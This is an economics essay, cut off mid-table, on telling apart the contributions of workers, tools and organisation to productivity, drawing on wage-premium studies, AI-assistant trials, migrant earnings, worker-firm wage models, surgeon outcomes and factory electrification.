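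The American evidence fits the pencil argument less well. Among the young high-school graduates Krueger studied, calculator users earned only 2% more, compared with 11% more for computer users, and higher pay was associated with using a computer but not with computer knowledge. DiNardo and Pischke reply that these workers had left school only two to four years earlier and may not yet have found jobs that rewarded their skills.

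Following the same workers over time should remove the effect of lasting differences between them. In a French study, computer users earned 7% more than non-users, but workers who started using a computer gained less than 1%. In a British study, about two thirds of computer users' wage premium remained after accounting for these differences. Wages can be slow to adjust, so these studies may understate a tool's value.

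In *The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited*, Spitz-Oener (2007) re-examined the question with the 1998–99 wave of the German survey. The pencil premium was now about 3% after she controlled for personal characteristics. When she also controlled for the tasks people did, the pencil premium was indistinguishable from zero, but the computer premium was still about 12%. The computer premium fell to 8% after she added controls for occupation, region and employer characteristics.

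Her explanation, which she calls speculative, is that computers took over routine tasks and made people better at analysis and dealing with others. In 1979 computer users and pencil users had much the same occupations. By 1998–99 computer users were still typically office workers, technicians and sales clerks, but pencil users were more often mechanics, electricians or nurses.

I think this result hurts the pencil comparison more than it hurts the argument behind it.

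By 1998–99, 92% of workers used pencils, so using one no longer distinguished office workers from anyone else. The wage premium for pencil use would therefore have disappeared even if pencils and computers had never made workers more productive and had only indicated what kind of worker used them. Workers who used calculators or sat down at work still earned more, though few people would think sitting down made them more productive. Spitz-Oener accepts that employers don't hand out computers at random.

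DiNardo and Pischke did not claim that computers had no effect. They cite Daniel Sichel and Stephen Oliner, who checked Krueger's premium against the growth of the whole economy. If the premium had been entirely due to productivity, computers would have added 0.38% a year to American output in the mid-1980s. Sichel and Oliner estimated about 0.16 percentage points.

### What the gap between users and non-users contains

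Let y₁ be what a worker produces with a tool and y₀ what the same worker produces without it. We only ever see one of the two for each worker at a given time. The gap that we can observe is

(average y₁ of users) − (average y₀ of non-users) = (average of y₁ − y₀ among users) + (average y₀ of users − average y₀ of non-users)

The first term on the right is the tool's effect on the workers who have it, and the second is the lead those workers would have had without it.

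Suppose workers with a tool make 12 units a day and workers without it make 10. The tool may add 2 units to the output of workers who are otherwise alike. But it may add nothing if its users would have made 12 without it, or reduce their output by 1 if they would have made 13. All three cases would produce the same data, so a larger sample wouldn't distinguish them. Statistical controls help only if they capture the relevant ability and if some equally able workers lack the tool.

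A tool that everybody can use may raise output a great deal without raising its users' pay, so it is better to measure output directly than to rely on wages. It is also better to assign the tool at random. The two groups would then have the same output on average without the tool, so the gap between them is the tool's effect. Repeating the comparison for stronger and weaker workers shows who gains more, at least on the chosen scale.

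### Trials of AI assistants

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a company that gave its customer-support agents an AI assistant in stages. This let them compare agents who already had the tool with agents still waiting for it, and check whether the first group's productivity had risen relative to the second's since it got the tool. The method works if both groups' productivity would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

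The assistant suggested replies while agents chatted with customers. Agents with access resolved 14% more issues per hour, and novices and low-skilled agents resolved 34% more, according to Legge's (2025) summary for Stanford's business school. The review *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) reports that the sample was 5,179 agents and that the assistant did not significantly help the most skilled. The results were public by 2023, so the assistant belongs to an early generation of language models.

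The developers had trained the assistant on millions of past support conversations. The tool therefore contained a record of how other agents had solved customers' problems, and some of the help it gave novices came from their colleagues' ability.

*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) reports that Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang's 2023 experiment on writing tasks, with participants recruited online, also points to smaller differences between workers. But an average can hide larger differences. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba in which an assistant cut response times by about 12% for one fifth of customer-service agents and raised them by about 9% for another fifth. Because these effects have opposite signs, measuring response times on a different scale could not remove the difference between them.

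How much time AI saves programmers depends heavily on the task. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers the same complex task and found that AI features from the summer of 2024 cut the time it took by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. An earlier experiment found a 56% speedup, but its participants wrote a very basic web server, a standard exercise that probably appears many times in a model's training data.

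In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied real work instead. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks on software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of February to June 2025.

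Tasks took 19% longer when developers were allowed to use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had predicted that AI would save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

The slowdown was larger on tasks the developers knew well, although the trial was too small for such comparisons to carry much weight. The projects averaged over a million lines of code, and developers said the AI lacked their unwritten knowledge of the code. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. This fits the pattern from customer support, where the people with the most to learn gained the most.

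The result is odd from the standpoint of a production function. The developers were free to ignore the AI, so permission to use it can't have reduced the best they could do. They may have misjudged when it would help, as their forecasts suggest, or accepted slower work because it took less effort. Either way, a tool's effect depends partly on the worker's skill at deciding when to use it.

A follow-up trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks began in August 2025, using newer tools that included agents that can edit and run code. METR (2026) reports that AI cut task times by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial and by 4% for the new recruits. The intervals, −38% to +9% and −15% to +9% respectively, both include zero.

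The follow-up also had the selection problem that randomisation was meant to solve. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. METR still assigned the submitted tasks at random, but developers were less likely to submit the ones on which AI helps most. METR also had trouble measuring hours for developers who ran several agents at once, and it had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It believes the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates.

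*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the same data, supports this. It found a speedup of 6% overall but 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a large benefit from AI.

Workers' own estimates are much larger. In November 2026, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that staff at the AI company Anthropic who used its most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR collected these estimates but considered them very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Staff had put little effort into their answers, and one person's gain may not carry over to the whole company. Such estimates can also get the direction of the effect wrong, as the developers' did in the 2025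 trial.

### Capital and skill

Economists had long expected new equipment to favour skilled workers. In 1969 Zvi Griliches proposed that machines replace unskilled workers more easily than skilled ones, an idea economists now call capital-skill complementarity. In 2000 Per Krusell and colleagues built this idea into a production function for the American economy to see how much cheaper equipment could explain the growing wage gap between skilled and unskilled workers.

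An extreme case shows the mechanism. Let S be skilled labour, U unskilled labour and K machines, and suppose that each machine does the work of one unskilled worker:

y = √(S · (U + K))

With 100 skilled workers, 100 unskilled workers and no machines, output is 100 and both kinds of worker have a marginal product of 0.5. If the firm adds 300 machines, output doubles to 200. The marginal product of skilled workers also doubles, to 1, while that of unskilled workers halves to 0.25. If wages equal marginal products, skilled workers now earn four times as much as unskilled workers, although nobody's skills have changed.

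This also rules out a single index of labour, because any conversion into "efficiency units" would have to change with the amount of equipment. At the margin, one skilled worker can replace one unskilled worker before the firm adds the machines and four afterwards.

In the United States in 1989, the wage premium for using a computer rose with education, from about 16% for someone with 12 years of schooling to 21% for someone with 16. In Germany in 1991–92, it fell with education, from about 19% to 8%. DiNardo and Pischke find this hard to reconcile with the idea that computers make educated workers more productive, since the technology was much the same in both countries. These figures also compare users with non-users, so they may partly reflect differences between the workers themselves.

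In most of the AI trials, less skilled workers gained more, the opposite of what Griliches found. Which skill a tool replaces may explain why these results differ from the older evidence.

### Doing the work and seeing what to do

Agrawal and colleagues model a worker who improves a product step by step, such as an engineer refining a design. In each round she spots a possible improvement with probability γ (gamma). If she spots one, she carries it out and gains M, the value of the improvement minus the cost of her effort. If she doesn't, the work ends. The expected value of the whole process, V, includes the same prospect again after each improvement:

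V = γ(M + V), which gives V = γM/(1 − γ)

The factor γ/(1 − γ) is the average number of improvements she makes. It is 1 for a worker with γ = 0.5 and 9 for a worker with γ = 0.9. If a tool raises M from 1 to 1.5, the first worker gains 0.5 and the second gains 4.5, because the second uses the tool nine times as often. The tool complements the ability to spot opportunities, which the paper calls opportunity judgment.

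Implementation skill, s, works differently. An hour of effort from a worker with skill s does s units of work. In one version of the model, the tool contributes θ (theta) units of work to each improvement, and the chance of success rises with the square root of the total work. With convenient units, this gives

M = s + θ/s

The term θ/s is the time the worker saves. A worker with s = 0.5 would take twice as long as one with s = 1 to do what the tool does, so she saves twice as much time. The formula holds as long as the tool does only part of the work. With θ = 0.1, the results for four workers are as follows.

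| Implementation skill s | Chance of spotting an improvement γ | V without the tool | V with the tool | Gain | Gain in % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 40% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 6.3 | 1.8 | 40% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 9.0 | 9.9 | 0.9 | 10% |

The percentage gain depends only on implementation skill, while the gain in units also depends heavily on γ. The trials above report percentages. If the model is roughly right, their results would show that AI replaces implementation skill, but not that it adds more units of output for people who see more to do.

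In this version, workers also take the tool's whole benefit as saved effort. They work less on each improvement, and each is just as likely to succeed as before. A trial that measured only the quality of each improvement would show no effect, even though the tool made every worker better off.

Agrawal and colleagues use the model to explain why computers seem to have widened wage gaps while AI has so far mostly narrowed differences within workplaces. If workers differ enough in implementation skill, a weak tool narrows the gaps because it helps slow workers most. As the tool improves, differences in γ matter more and the gaps widen again. If workers differ only in γ, the gaps widen from the start.

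The paper describes a third ability, payoff judgment, or knowing what to do with a result. An AI diagnosis is of little use to a doctor who doesn't know how to treat the disease. Better payoff judgment makes the tool more valuable only if the tool makes diagnoses more accurate even after any reduction in the doctor's own effort.

Direct evidence for these distinctions is thin because few studies measure the abilities separately. In a university debating competition, Roldán-Monés randomly gave some participants an AI tool. Weaker debaters improved in clarity, while stronger ones improved in credibility, rhetoric and refutation. Agrawal and colleagues interpret clarity as implementation and the rest as judgment, although the experiment was not designed to test that division. In Kenya, AI business advice did not help the weakest small firms, which suggests that people need some minimum skill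 to use a tool at all. The model is consistent with both narrowing and widening gaps, so testing it properly requires independent measures of judgment.

It also assumes that the tool leaves γ unchanged. This assumption fits drawing software better than a chatbot that can propose the next improvement. If such a chatbot also replaced opportunity judgment, raising everyone's γ to 0.9, a worker who started at 0.5 would make nine times as many improvements as before, while one who started at 0.9 would make no more.

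Even with γ fixed, the model shows why "ability" can't be a single input. A worker with s = 1 and γ = ½ and another with s = 0.5 and γ = ⅔ each produce a value of 1 without the tool, so any single measure of ability has to rank them equally. With the tool, the first produces 1.1 and the second 1.4. The rate at which implementation skill trades off against opportunity judgment depends on the tool, so the two fail the test of separability. Likewise, two AI models that perform equally well without tools could perform differently once both have them.

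## How much does the same worker produce in another country, firm or hospital?

Another way to separate the effects of a worker's ability and her tools is to compare her pay before and after she moves. A migrant who takes a job abroad keeps her skills but leaves behind the machines, colleagues and managers she used to work with. If her pay triples when she moves, her ability can't be the reason, because it hasn't changed.

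### Moving to the United States

Clemens, Montenegro and Pritchett (2008), in *The Place Premium*, used wage records for more than two million workers to compare people in the United States with people in 42 developing countries. They matched workers by country of birth, country of education, years of schooling, experience, sex and whether they lived in a town. For example, they compared a man born and educated in Peru who works in the United States with a similar man who works in Peru.

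The two men may still differ in ways that surveys don't record. The one who was willing to leave home may also be more enterprising. As with computer users, part of the gap may come from this difference rather than from the move. Suppose the measured wage ratio is 3.9, and migrants already earned 1.5 times as much as similar people before they left. Moving then multiplied their wages by 3.9/1.5, or 2.6.

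Clemens and colleagues estimated that lead by five methods, using evidence that included new data on the kinds of people who emigrate from nine of the countries. They concluded that ignoring the lead overstates the gain, but that the overstatement is "typically modest in magnitude". After adjusting for the lead, they estimated that a Peruvian earns about 2.6 times as much in the United States as the same person would in Peru. The ratio is about 3.5 for a Filipino and over 7 for a Haitian.

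In a revised version of the paper, Clemens, Montenegro and Pritchett (2019) instead give lower bounds on the gain, which require only an upper limit on how unusual migrants are. For low-skilled men, the barriers to moving are equivalent to an average charge of more than $13,700 per worker per year.

### The same person before and after

Hendricks and Schoellman (2017), in *Human Capital and Development Accounting*, compared each migrant's earnings before and after moving, instead of using matching. Their main source is a survey of people who received permanent residence in the United States in 2003. They used the answers to estimate how much of the income gap between countries is due to where people work and how much is due to differences between the workers themselves.

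The division starts from a production function for a whole country:

Y = K^β · (A · H)^(1−β)

Y is the country's output, K its physical capital and H the total human capital of its workers, meaning their skills and knowledge. A is total factor productivity, which covers whatever the measured inputs don't account for. Dividing both sides by Y^β and raising the result to the power 1/(1 − β) gives

Y = (K/Y)^(β/(1−β)) · A · H

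Dividing by the number of workers then gives y = z · h, where y is output per worker, h is average human capital and z = (K/Y)^(β/(1−β)) · A combines everything that stays behind when a worker leaves. Holding K/Y fixed means that human capital's measured contribution includes the effect of any machines that a more skilled workforce attracts.

If employers compete for workers, a unit of human capital earns its marginal product, which is (1 − β)Y/H, or (1 − β)z. A worker with hᵢ units earns hᵢ times as much, so

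log wage = log[(1 − β)z] + log hᵢ

The first term is the country component and the second is the worker's human capital. When a worker moves to another country, her human capital stays the same, so the rise in her log wage equals the difference in log z between the two countries. Dividing that rise by the gap in log output per worker gives the country's share of the gap, and the rest is the share due to human capital.

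The country's share averaged 38% for migrants from countries with less than a quarter of American output per worker, and human capital accounted for the other 62%. The table divides these migrants into three groups and shows hourly wages in 2003 dollars, adjusted for price differences.

| Output per worker at home, relative to the US | Wage before | Wage after | Wage gain | Gap in output per worker | Human capital share |
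|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1/16 | $2.82 | $8.91 | 3.2 times | 31.8 times | 66% |
| 1/16 to 1/8 | $4.19 | $11.83 | 2.8 times | 11.9 times | 58% |
| 1/8 to 1/4 | $4.95 | $9.48 | 1.9 times | 5.6 times | 63% |

### Why a tripled wage still leaves most of the gap to the person

Hendricks and Schoellman find wage gains about the same size as those in the first study, which found that place matters enormously. Their results seem to contradict that study because they compare the gains with something much larger.

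The average American worker produces 31.8 times as much as the average worker in the poorest group of countries. Moving to the United States multiplies a migrant's wage by 3.2. Since 31.8 is 3.2 × 9.9, the place accounts for a factor of 3.2 (34% of the gap in logs) and the people for the remaining factor of 9.9. On this model, if an average worker from one of these countries moved to the United States, her output would more than triple but would still be about a tenth of the average American's.

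The shares are in logs because shares in units of output would depend on the order of the changes. If output starts at 1, changing the place first adds 2.2, and then changing the people adds 28.6. Changing the people first adds 8.9, and then changing the place adds 21.9. The place's share of the same gap could therefore be anywhere from 7% to 71%.

The two studies disagree about how unusual migrants are. For the poorest group, Hendricks and Schoellman break the gap between what migrants earn in America and what people at home earn into three factors. Moving accounts for a factor of 3.2, the migrants' age and schooling for 2.6, and advantages that don't show up in age or schooling for 2.3. Matching migrants to people at home by age and schooling would remove the second factor but not the third. It would therefore put the gain from moving at 3.2 × 2.3, or about 7.4 times, which is more than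 double the 3.2 attributable to moving.

This may be partly because the studies looked at different migrants. The permanent residents from the poorest countries had 13 years of schooling on average, and only one of them had worked in farming, fishing or forestry. Mexican migrants in another survey, many of them farm workers, had earned about as much as other Mexicans before they left. A correction that works for one group can be badly wrong for the other.

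Comparing each migrant before and after the move removes the effect of lasting advantages like these. But if people tend to move when they have the most to gain, the comparison would still make the country's share look too large. Hendricks and Schoellman are somewhat reassured by studies of visa lotteries, where chance decides who can go. Those studies typically find similar gains relative to the gap in output per worker.

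### Who gains more, and who takes a worse job

People who make the same move do not all gain by the same percentage, although the formula implies that they do. Among migrants from poor countries and Mexico, those who had never been to high school gained 82% more than college graduates. Hendricks and Schoellman explain this by scarcity. Educated workers are plentiful in the United States, so a graduate's skills earn less there, relative to other labour, than they did at home, while a labourer's earn more.

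Graduates' gains therefore understate the country component, and labourers' gains overstate it. Using each group's gains separately gives a range of about one-half to two-thirds for human capital's share, and further assumptions give an estimate of 60%. The same finding is also evidence against measuring a country's workers in efficiency units.

Migrants also often can't use the skills they bring. About two-thirds of those from poor countries moved into an occupation that pays Americans less than their old one does. A doctor who becomes a taxi driver gains little from moving, which makes the country component look small. Hendricks and Schoellman correct for this by adding the difference between the average pay of American doctors and taxi drivers to her wage. This correction lowers human capital's share from 62% to 55%. Among migrants who had a job offer before they left, the share is 45%.

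Together, these corrections lower the share to about half. They assume that licensing rules or similar barriers keep the doctor out of medicine. If she isn't qualified by American standards, the original 62% is right.

The estimate also varies a good deal with the sample. In surveys of Latin American migrants, including people who entered illegally, human capital's share was 80% for the poor countries and 38% once Mexicans were included. "Human capital" here means everything that travels with the worker, including the health and schooling she got in her home country, so 62% is not the share due to inborn differences between workers.

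### Following workers between firms

A move between countries changes the laws, the language and the price of skill all at once. A change of employer within one country is a cleaner comparison, and tax and social security records contain millions of them. In 1999 John Abowd, Francis Kramarz and David Margolis proposed a model for using such records, which economists call AKM. Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa (2026), in *A Users' Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects*, write it as

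log wage = α + ψ + (experience and other measured characteristics) + chance

The worker effect α (alpha) goes with the worker from job to job. The firm effect ψ (psi) is a premium the firm pays all its workers. Because the two effects add in logs, a firm with a high ψ raises everyone's pay by the same percentage.

Suppose firm 1 pays 25% more than firm 2 for the same worker. If we ignore experience and chance, three workers might earn these hourly wages.

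| Worker | At firm 1 | At firm 2 | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $30 | $24 | From firm 1 to firm 2 |
| Ben | $20 | $16 | From firm 1 to firm 2 |
| Carla | $40 | $32 | From firm 2 to firm 1 |

Ana and Ben each lose 20% of their wage when they move, and Carla gains 25% by moving the other way. In logs, both changes are 0.22, with opposite signs. Ana earns one and a half times as much as Ben at either firm. We can measure the firms' premiums from the moves and the differences between workers from wages within the same firm.

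If nobody had moved, we would know only that Ana and Ben earn $30 and $20 at firm 1 and that Carla earns $32 at firm 2. Firm 1 might pay generously, or it might have hired workers who would earn well anywhere. We could add any number to firm 1's ψ and subtract the same number from Ana's and Ben's α without changing any wage. Without movers, the data determine only the sum of a worker's α and the firm's ψ, however many workers and years they cover.

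Researchers can compare pay at two firms that don't exchange workers directly, as long as a chain of worker moves links them. If firm 1 pays 10% more than firm 3, and firm 2 pays 4% more than firm 3, then firm 1 pays about 6% more than firm 2. Because firms without such a link can't be compared, researchers usually keep the largest group of linked firms and drop the rest, mostly small firms that exchange few workers with others. Even within the group they can only measure differences between firms, so they set one value by convention, for example by making the average premium zero.

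The statistical model allows able workers to seek out high-paying firms, but it assumes that moves don't depend on the chance part of pay. If people tend to leave after an unlucky year, their pay will recover at the next firm, and the model will wrongly attribute the recovery to that firm. An experimenter who runs the same AI model in several harnesses can avoid this error by choosing which models to run in which harnesses.

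### How much of the variation in pay comes from firms?

Once we have the effects, we can divide up the variance of log wages, a measure of how widely they are spread:

variance of log wages = variance of α + variance of ψ + 2 × covariance of α and ψ + variance of chance

This leaves out measured characteristics such as experience. The covariance is positive when high-wage workers tend to work at high-paying firms. It reflects how workers and firms are matched, so it can't be attributed to either alone.

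In the United States from 2007 to 2013, differences between workers accounted for 59% of the variance of log earnings, differences between firms for 10%, and the covariance between the two for 13%. Differences in average pay between firms made up 39% of the total variance, and most of that came from differences in who the firms employed.

Estimates like these can overstate how much firms matter, because many firms have few movers. Suppose only two people ever joined a firm, and one of them happened to get a large raise for some other reason. The model then overestimates the firm's premium and underestimates the ability of everyone who works there. Such errors make the estimated spread of ψ too wide and the covariance too low. Adding more firms to the data doesn't help if each still has only two movers.

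Bonhomme and colleagues show how much this matters in data from five countries. Before correction, firms accounted for 12 to 24% of the variance, and the covariance was negative in three countries. After correction, firms accounted for 5 to 17%, and the covariance was positive in all five countries, at 4 to 13%. The negative covariance, which implied that good workers avoid good firms, was therefore an artefact of the method.

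The same economists had earlier reduced the problem by grouping similar firms. In *A Distributional Framework for Matched Employer Employee Data*, Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa (2018) studied about 600,000 Swedish men in 2002 and 2004. They sorted nearly 44,000 firms into ten classes by their distribution of earnings, so that each class had many movers. Workers accounted for 60% of the variance, firm classes for 2.6% and the covariance for 12%. A worker one standard deviation above the average earned about 31% more, while a firm class one standard deviation above the average paid about 6% more.

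Variance shares measure only how much existing workers and firms differ, so a small share for firms doesn't mean that firms contribute little to production. If every firm had identical machines, the machines would explain none of the variation in pay, yet output might fall to nothing without them.

### Do good firms help everyone equally?

AKM does not include an interaction in logs, meaning a part of pay specific to a particular pairing of worker and firm. To test whether this omission matters, the Swedish study divided workers into six types and let each pairing of worker type and firm class have its own average. The additive version explained 74.8% of the variance and the version with all the pairings explained 75.8%, so log earnings in Sweden were close to additive.

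One percentage point is small compared with the whole variance, but less so compared with the 2.6% due to firm classes. The departures were mostly among lower-paid workers, who gained more from working at high-paying firms. If workers were reassigned to firms at random and each pairing kept its present pay, average log earnings would rise by 0.005, or about half a percent. Earnings would rise at the bottom of the distribution and fall at the top.

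Other researchers have found that firms pay different premiums to men and women, and to workers of different races. The Swedish study also extended the model to allow for workers leaving after low pay and for lasting effects of a previous employer, and found both.

The larger difficulty is that wages are an imperfect measure of output. A firm may pay well because it shares its profits or because the work is unpleasant, or badly because its workers have no other job options. Swedish unions may also have kept pay similar across firms that differ in productivity. The ten firm classes accounted for 89% of the differences in average log earnings between firms, but only 18% of the differences in log value added per worker.

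Ranking firms by wages can put them in the wrong order of productivity, as Jan Eeckhout and Philipp Kircher showed in 2011. Suppose finding staff takes time, and a highly productive firm considers hiring someone better suited to a less productive one. Hiring her means giving up the chance of a better match, so the firm will do it only if she accepts lower pay. She may then earn less at the more productive firm. Additive wages are therefore weak evidence that production is additive.

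### Surgeons who work at several hospitals

Patient survival is a clear measure of performance in heart surgery. Many American heart surgeons are freelancers who operate at more than one hospital in the same year, so researchers can compare one surgeon's results at different hospitals without waiting for the surgeon to change jobs.

Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, found that surgeons had better results at a hospital when they had operated more often there, while operations at other hospitals made no such difference. Besides improving her technique, a surgeon who practises at a hospital probably learns how a particular team works and where its weaknesses are. Surgeons may also bring more patients to the hospitals where they do best, which would produce some of the same pattern.

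Colleagues seem to account for a large part of the difference. Chen (2021), in *Team-Specific Human Capital and Team Performance*, studied two heart procedures and measured how much the doctor who performed the procedure had worked with the doctors who cared for the patient in hospital. When this shared experience was one standard deviation higher, deaths within 30 days were 10 to 14% lower. This kind of skill exists only between particular colleagues, so it shouldn't be counted as either doctor's own ability, and both lose it when one of them leaves.

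In *Should Top Surgeons Practice at Top Hospitals?*, Mourot (2024) fitted a model like AKM to heart bypass operations, but used survival instead of wages and allowed interactions between surgeon and hospital. Her data cover about 111,000 patients treated by 2,911 surgeons at 1,167 hospitals from 2011 to 2017. All were insured by Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, and about 5% of the patients died within 30 days.

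The best surgeons had high patient survival rates at almost any hospital, while weaker surgeons did much better at good hospitals. Mourot connects this with medical research finding that skilled surgeons cause fewer complications and that good hospitals are better at saving patients who have them. Weaker surgeons therefore benefit more from a good hospital, because more of their patients have complications.

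The better surgeons tended to work at the better hospitals. Mourot estimates that assigning surgeons at random would reduce deaths by 6%, and that sending the weakest surgeons to the best hospitals would reduce them by 20%, or about 800 deaths a year among Medicare patients. More than half of that reduction would be possible without moving surgeons out of their region.

Such gains can arise even when the logs are additive. Suppose a good hospital halves every surgeon's death rate, and each surgeon operates on 100 patients.

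| | Ordinary hospital | Good hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Strong surgeon | 2 deaths | 1 death |
| Weak surgeon | 10 deaths | 5 deaths |

When the strong surgeon works at the good hospital and the weak surgeon at the bad one, 11 patients die. If they swap hospitals, 7 die. The good hospital halves deaths for both surgeons, so its effect is the same in logs. But lives are what matter here, and the good hospital saves five of the weak surgeon's patients and one of the strong surgeon's. So a log wage model can fit well even when reassigning workers would bring large gains.

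Mourot's estimates hold each surgeon's and hospital's performance fixed when surgeons move between hospitals. The two earlier studies suggest this assumption is optimistic, at least at first, because a surgeon who moves leaves behind the teams she has learned to work with.

Similarly, Kirabo Jackson estimated in 2013 that between 10 and 40% of the effect researchers usually attribute to a teacher comes from the match between that teacher and the school.

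### Star analysts who change firms

Stock analysts should be among the workers whose performance depends least on their employer, because they study companies and advise investors, and need little equipment that another bank couldn't supply. In 2008 Boris Groysberg, Linda-Eling Lee and Ashish Nanda published a study of 1,052 analysts at 78 American investment banks. A magazine's annual poll of investors had ranked these analysts among the best in their field.

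On average, star analysts' performance fell immediately when they changed employer and stayed lower for at least five years. The decline was largest for those who moved to weaker firms or moved alone. Those who moved between equally strong firms recovered after about two years, and those who moved to stronger firms or took colleagues with them showed no significant decline.

Analysts become stars after good years, and good years are partly luck, so some decline would be likely even without a move. Luck alone wouldn't explain why the decline depended on where analysts went and whom they brought. But analysts weren't assigned to their new firms at random, and one whose work was already getting worse may have had to settle for a weaker bank. The rankings also measure clients' opinions, which the bank's name may influence.

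The analysts who took colleagues with them kept part of their old setting when they changed firms, so their steady results don't show that the skill was theirs alone. This is a difficulty for every study of movers.

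## Why do new tools often yield little until work is reorganised?

When the star analysts changed banks, they left behind their colleagues and routines. Economists treat these as part of a third input, organisation, which also covers the layout of a workplace, the order in which people do the work and who may decide what. If o stands for organisation, output becomes y = F(c, a, o). The marginal product of the tools, a, can depend heavily on o, so a better tool may add almost nothing until people reorganise the work around it.

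### The electric motor

The best-known example is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Economists at the time were puzzled that productivity was growing slowly even though computers had spread widely. David replied that in 1900 people could have seen dynamos (electric generators) "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and took about two more decades to reach half.

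In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) used engineers' reports to reconstruct how factories ran. Before electricity, a steam engine or water wheel turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows along the shaft. The shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use. If a shaft broke, a whole room or even the whole factory stopped.

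At first, manufacturers replaced the engine with a large motor and kept everything else. In one Connecticut mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. Fuel was usually only 0.5 to 3% of a product's cost, so even a large saving hardly mattered. Later, they gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, and eventually they put a motor on every machine.

Individual motors often needed five to seven times as much total capacity as one motor driving the whole group, because each had to handle its machine's heaviest load. But the machines no longer had to stand near a shaft. Manufacturers could arrange them in the order the work passed through them, and could run cranes where the belts had been. In 1901 the engineering professor F. B. Crocker summarised reports of 20 to 30% more output from the same floor space, machinery and workers. The superintendent of a locomotive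 works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power.

Those reports came from enthusiasts, and national productivity rose much later. On the index Devine uses, output per hour in American manufacturing rose by 12% between 1909 and 1919 and by 72% between 1919 and 1929. Electricity had overtaken steam by 1920, so the surge came after much of the switch. Output per unit of capital, which had halved over the previous forty years, also began to rise. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) attribute the surge to a new kind of factory, built around electricity, that saved both labour and fixed capital.

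The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* reports that mains power also became cheaper and more reliable in the 1920s, and that new limits on immigration made workers more expensive. These causes are hard to separate because, according to *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), the loss of census records left little data on individual factories.

### Changes that pay only together

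Paul Milgrom and John Roberts gave a general explanation in 1990 for why owners didn't rearrange their factories sooner. Some changes are profitable only when made together. Suppose a factory's yearly profit depends on its power source and layout as follows.

| | Old layout | New layout |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine and shafts | 100 | 90 |
| A motor on each machine | 95 | 130 |

An owner who starts at 100 loses 5 by buying the motors first, loses 10 by moving the machines first, and gains 30 by doing both. An owner who tries one change at a time and keeps only what helps will reject both and stay at 100. Some owners kept the old arrangement for a long time. A shoe factory in Maine drove its machines from an electrically powered shaft until 1962.

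The motors add 40 with the new layout and −5 with the old one, so the motors and the new layout are complements. This holds on any measurement scale because the sign of the motors' effect changes with the layout.

Milgrom and Roberts focused mainly on modern factories, where programmable machines are most profitable if the firm also makes smaller batches, holds less stock and offers more varied products. A firm that copies only one of these practices from a successful rival may do worse than before.

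The table also shows why output is a poor guide to the quality of workers or tools. If an owner buys the motors but moves the machines only after five years, profit stays at 95 until the move and then jumps by 37%, although neither the workers nor the motors have improved. Output from an AI system could jump in the same way after a change to its harness, which does for a model some of what organisation does for a worker.

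### Computers and American management

In 2002 Timothy Bresnahan, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt published a study of about 300 large American firms. They matched records of the firms' computers with a mid-1990s survey that asked, in part, how far employees worked in self-managing teams and chose their own methods. Firms with more computers tended to organise work this way and to employ more educated people. Computers were also associated with higher output in the firms that did so. In a 1998 article, Brynjolfsson and Hitt estimated that firms with both computers and decentralised work were about 5% more productive than firms with neither, and warned that computers without decentralised work could leave a firm worse off.

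But the pencil problem applies to firms too, because a well-run firm might buy computers, delegate decisions and make more money without any of the three causing the others.

In 2012, Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen compared several thousand British workplaces, some of which belonged to American multinationals. All of them hired from the same labour market and could buy the same computers. The American-owned workplaces got more output from their computers than those owned by other foreign multinationals, particularly in industries that used computers heavily, such as retailing.

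They also looked at takeovers, which resemble a movers design in which the workplace stays put and the owner changes. Computers became more productive in workplaces taken over by American firms, but not in those taken over by other foreign multinationals. In a separate sample of about 700 firms in seven European countries, tougher practices for promoting, rewarding and dismissing staff explained most of the American advantage. American buyers might still have picked the workplaces with the most to gain, or brought better software with their managers.

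### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising takes up time that people could have spent making things to sell. A firm's accounts record their wages but usually not the value of the new routines they design. In 2021 Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson showed that this omission makes productivity growth look too low in a technology's early years and too high later, a pattern they call the productivity J-curve.

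Suppose a firm has 100 workers, who each make one unit of goods a year. In the second year, 20 of them stop making goods and redesign the work. In the third year everyone makes goods again, and the new routines add 10 units.

| Year | Goods made | Measured output per worker | Value of new routines, at cost | Goods plus new routines |
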